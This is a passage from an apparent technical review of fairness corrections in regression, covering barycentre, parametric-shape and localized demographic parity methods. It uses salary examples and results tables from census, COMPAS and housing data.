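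The shrinking method gives a weighted average of the original and fair predictions, plus a constant, so it is closely related to Chzhen and Schreuder's partial correction. In the income experiment, it shrinks changes of almost ±1 to ±0.1, which puts about 90% of the weight on the original prediction. If the fair prediction were the barycentre correction, 81% of the unfairness $U$ would remain.

When incomes are skewed, the correction has to change some recommended salaries by large amounts. In the earlier example with equally skewed salaries, it multiplies every recommended salary in the higher-paid group by 0.722. A salary of 45,000 falls by about 12,500, and one of 400,000 falls by about 111,000. A fixed limit on how much any one salary can change would affect the highest salaries first and leave the groups' upper tails unequal.

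### Choosing the shape of the fair scores

Researchers can also choose a normal distribution for the fair scores instead of assuming one for the data. In *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) let the user pick the family of distributions for these scores. They suggest a normal distribution for university grades and use the skewed Gumbel distribution for log wages. Their method computes the barycentre, finds the closest member of the chosen family and gives each person the value at their rank. If the barycentre theorem's conditions hold, the scores satisfy demographic parity whatever the distribution of the data, up to estimation error.

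Hu and colleagues prove that the added error is at most twice the sum of the usual price of parity and the squared distance from the barycentre to the chosen family. The factor of two is unnecessary. At each rank the barycentre is the weighted mean of the groups' quantiles, so for any target distribution $\mu$,

$$\sum_a p_a\,W_2^2(\nu_a,\mu) = U(\eta) + W_2^2(\bar\nu,\mu).$$

The extra loss is therefore exactly the squared distance from the barycentre to the target. So the method, which Hu and colleagues present as an approximation, gives the best fair score in the chosen family.

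The formula also shows how much error a normal distribution can add to salary predictions. If the barycentre is lognormal with a log-spread of 1.0, replacing it with the closest normal distribution increases the squared error by 42% of the barycentre's variance and gives 16% of people a negative predicted salary. With a log-spread of 0.5, the figures are 12% and 2%.

Hu and colleagues tested the Gumbel shape on census data by fitting it to fair predictions for California and applying it to Texas. They added errors to some of the Texan training wages and measured the squared error in log wages.

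| Training wages with added errors | Barycentre only | With the Gumbel shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.553 | 0.569 |
| 25% | 0.711 | 0.709 |
| 50% | 1.873 | 1.737 |
| 75% | 5.704 | 4.764 |

On clean data, the imposed shape raised the error by 3%. When three quarters of the wages were corrupted, it lowered the error by 16%. The experiment included no normal or other alternative shape, so the benefit may come mostly from the imported mean and spread. The tenfold rise in squared error is also puzzling. If 0.5 is the scale of the stated gamma distribution, the added values averaged 0.5, which could not plausibly cause so large a rise.

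Another claimed benefit of giving the scores a normal shape is less unfairness towards subgroups that the data do not identify. On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, it reduced the measured gap for an unrecorded older group from 0.116 to 0.045. But the method passes everyone's fair score through the same increasing function, so the smaller gap comes from a change in the scale of the scores, and everyone's rank stays the same. A programme that selects the top 10% would choose the same people with or without the imposed shape.

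### Parity only where decisions are made

Groups with equal means and standard deviations can still differ widely in their share of high scorers, because both statistics average over everyone. Cantelli's inequality gives the exact limits for a group with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share scoring 2 or more can be anything from zero to 20%, and the share scoring 3 or more anything from zero to 10%. In a normal distribution, these shares are 2.3% and 0.13%. An organisation that monitors or rewards only high scorers therefore cannot rely on the affine correction to treat groups equally, as the earlier normal–exponential example showed.

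Two 2026 methods address this by enforcing parity only in chosen regions. Le Nhat and colleagues' method equalizes only the upper part of the distribution. The user can fix the share of each group below the threshold or use the method to calculate the share that adds the least error. Like the quantile correction, the method estimates ranks and quantiles from unlabelled records. For any data distribution and any predictor, the expected largest gap above the threshold is at most a constant divided by the square root of the smallest group's expected sample size. The accuracy guarantee is narrower. Like Chzhen and Schreuder's guarantee for post-processing, it does not cover normal or lognormal scores.

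*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* equalizes only selected points of the distribution. The user chooses thresholds $z_m$ and shares $\ell_m$, and every group must have a share $\ell_m$ of its scores at or below $z_m$. Each person in group $a$ receives the value $y$ on a grid that minimizes

$$p_a\,(y-\eta)^2 + \sum_m \lambda_{a,m}\,\mathbf{1}\{y\le z_m\}.$$

A positive $\lambda_{a,m}$ penalizes scores at or below the threshold. The method raises a score to just above the threshold if the penalty exceeds the loss added by the move, and otherwise only rounds the score to the grid. With a negative value, it lowers scores instead. It finds the $\lambda_{a,m}$ values by convex optimization on unlabelled data. In a variant, the user chooses only the thresholds, and each group's share of scores at or below each threshold must match the population's.

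The grid is a problem for skewed outcomes. The method assumes that outcomes lie between $-A$ and $A$ (here $A$ is a limit, not the attribute), and the recommended number of grid points, $K$, is about $N^{1/3}$ for $N$ unlabelled records. With incomes up to one million and 8,000 records, the grid has 20 points, spaced more than 100,000 apart. Working in logarithms would help and preserve parity. The simulations use 201 points and at most 4,000 records, so the term $K^2/N$ in the fairness bound is at least 10, although no violation can exceed 1.

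The earlier example of two equal-sized groups whose wages follow $N(10,2^2)$ and $N(14,4^2)$ shows how the two approaches differ at a decision threshold of 16. All three corrections below put 9.1% of each group above that threshold.

| Correction | Added error | Share above 16 | Share above 18 | Gap in average wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1%, 30.9% | 0%, 15.9% | 4.0 |
| Equal shares at 16 only | 0.6 | 9.1%, 9.1% | 0%, 9.1% | 3.5 |
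| Equal distributions above 16 | 1.7 | 9.1%, 9.1% | 2.3%, 2.3% | 3.0 |
| Full parity | 5.0 | 9.1%, 9.1% | 2.3%, 2.3% | 0 |

Of the 5 units of error that full parity adds, 3.7 come from people below the top 9.1%. If the organisation makes no decision about these people, that added error brings no benefit. Full parity is worth the added error when every score has consequences, as with a recommended salary or insurance premium. Equalising only the top would leave three quarters of the pay gap in place.

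A badly chosen threshold can also make the result misleading. If the same share of each group is selected at 16, the result looks fair to an auditor who checks only that threshold. But if the organisation later raises it to 18, it selects 9.1% of the higher-paid group and nobody from the other. Equal distributions above 16 would keep the shares equal at any higher threshold, but not necessarily at a lower one.

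Both local corrections create abrupt differences near the threshold. With equal distributions above 16, someone in the lower-paid group with a market wage of 12.6 keeps that wage, while someone with 12.7 gets slightly more than 16. In the other group, 22% of people receive exactly 16. Le Nhat and colleagues observe a similar gap and cluster in their simulated scores.

On real data, both papers show their trade-offs only in plots. Le Nhat and colleagues tested random forests on the crime and law school data, and on median house values in 20,640 Californian areas grouped into north and south. As the threshold fell, error rose and the KS distance fell, both moving from the unconstrained predictor's values towards those of full parity. House values are skewed, but this dataset caps them at 5, which cuts off the upper tail. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* reports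 a similar pattern on the crime data. Neither paper includes the affine correction, so neither measures how badly it performs in the tail.

Choosing the region is partly a policy decision. The EU's pay transparency directive and the UK's gender pay gap rules, for example, require employers to report medians and quartiles. An employer could equalize those figures and still pay the top 10% of men and women very differently. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* therefore recommends publishing the chosen thresholds, testing alternatives and checking the tails separately.

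High thresholds are also hard to estimate because few records lie above them. If the target is the top 1% of a group and the method estimates the threshold from 500 records, only about five lie above it. The true share above the estimated threshold would typically differ from 1% by about 0.4 percentage points. An error of that size is small in KS distance, but it could mean selecting 1.4% of one group and 0.6% of another.
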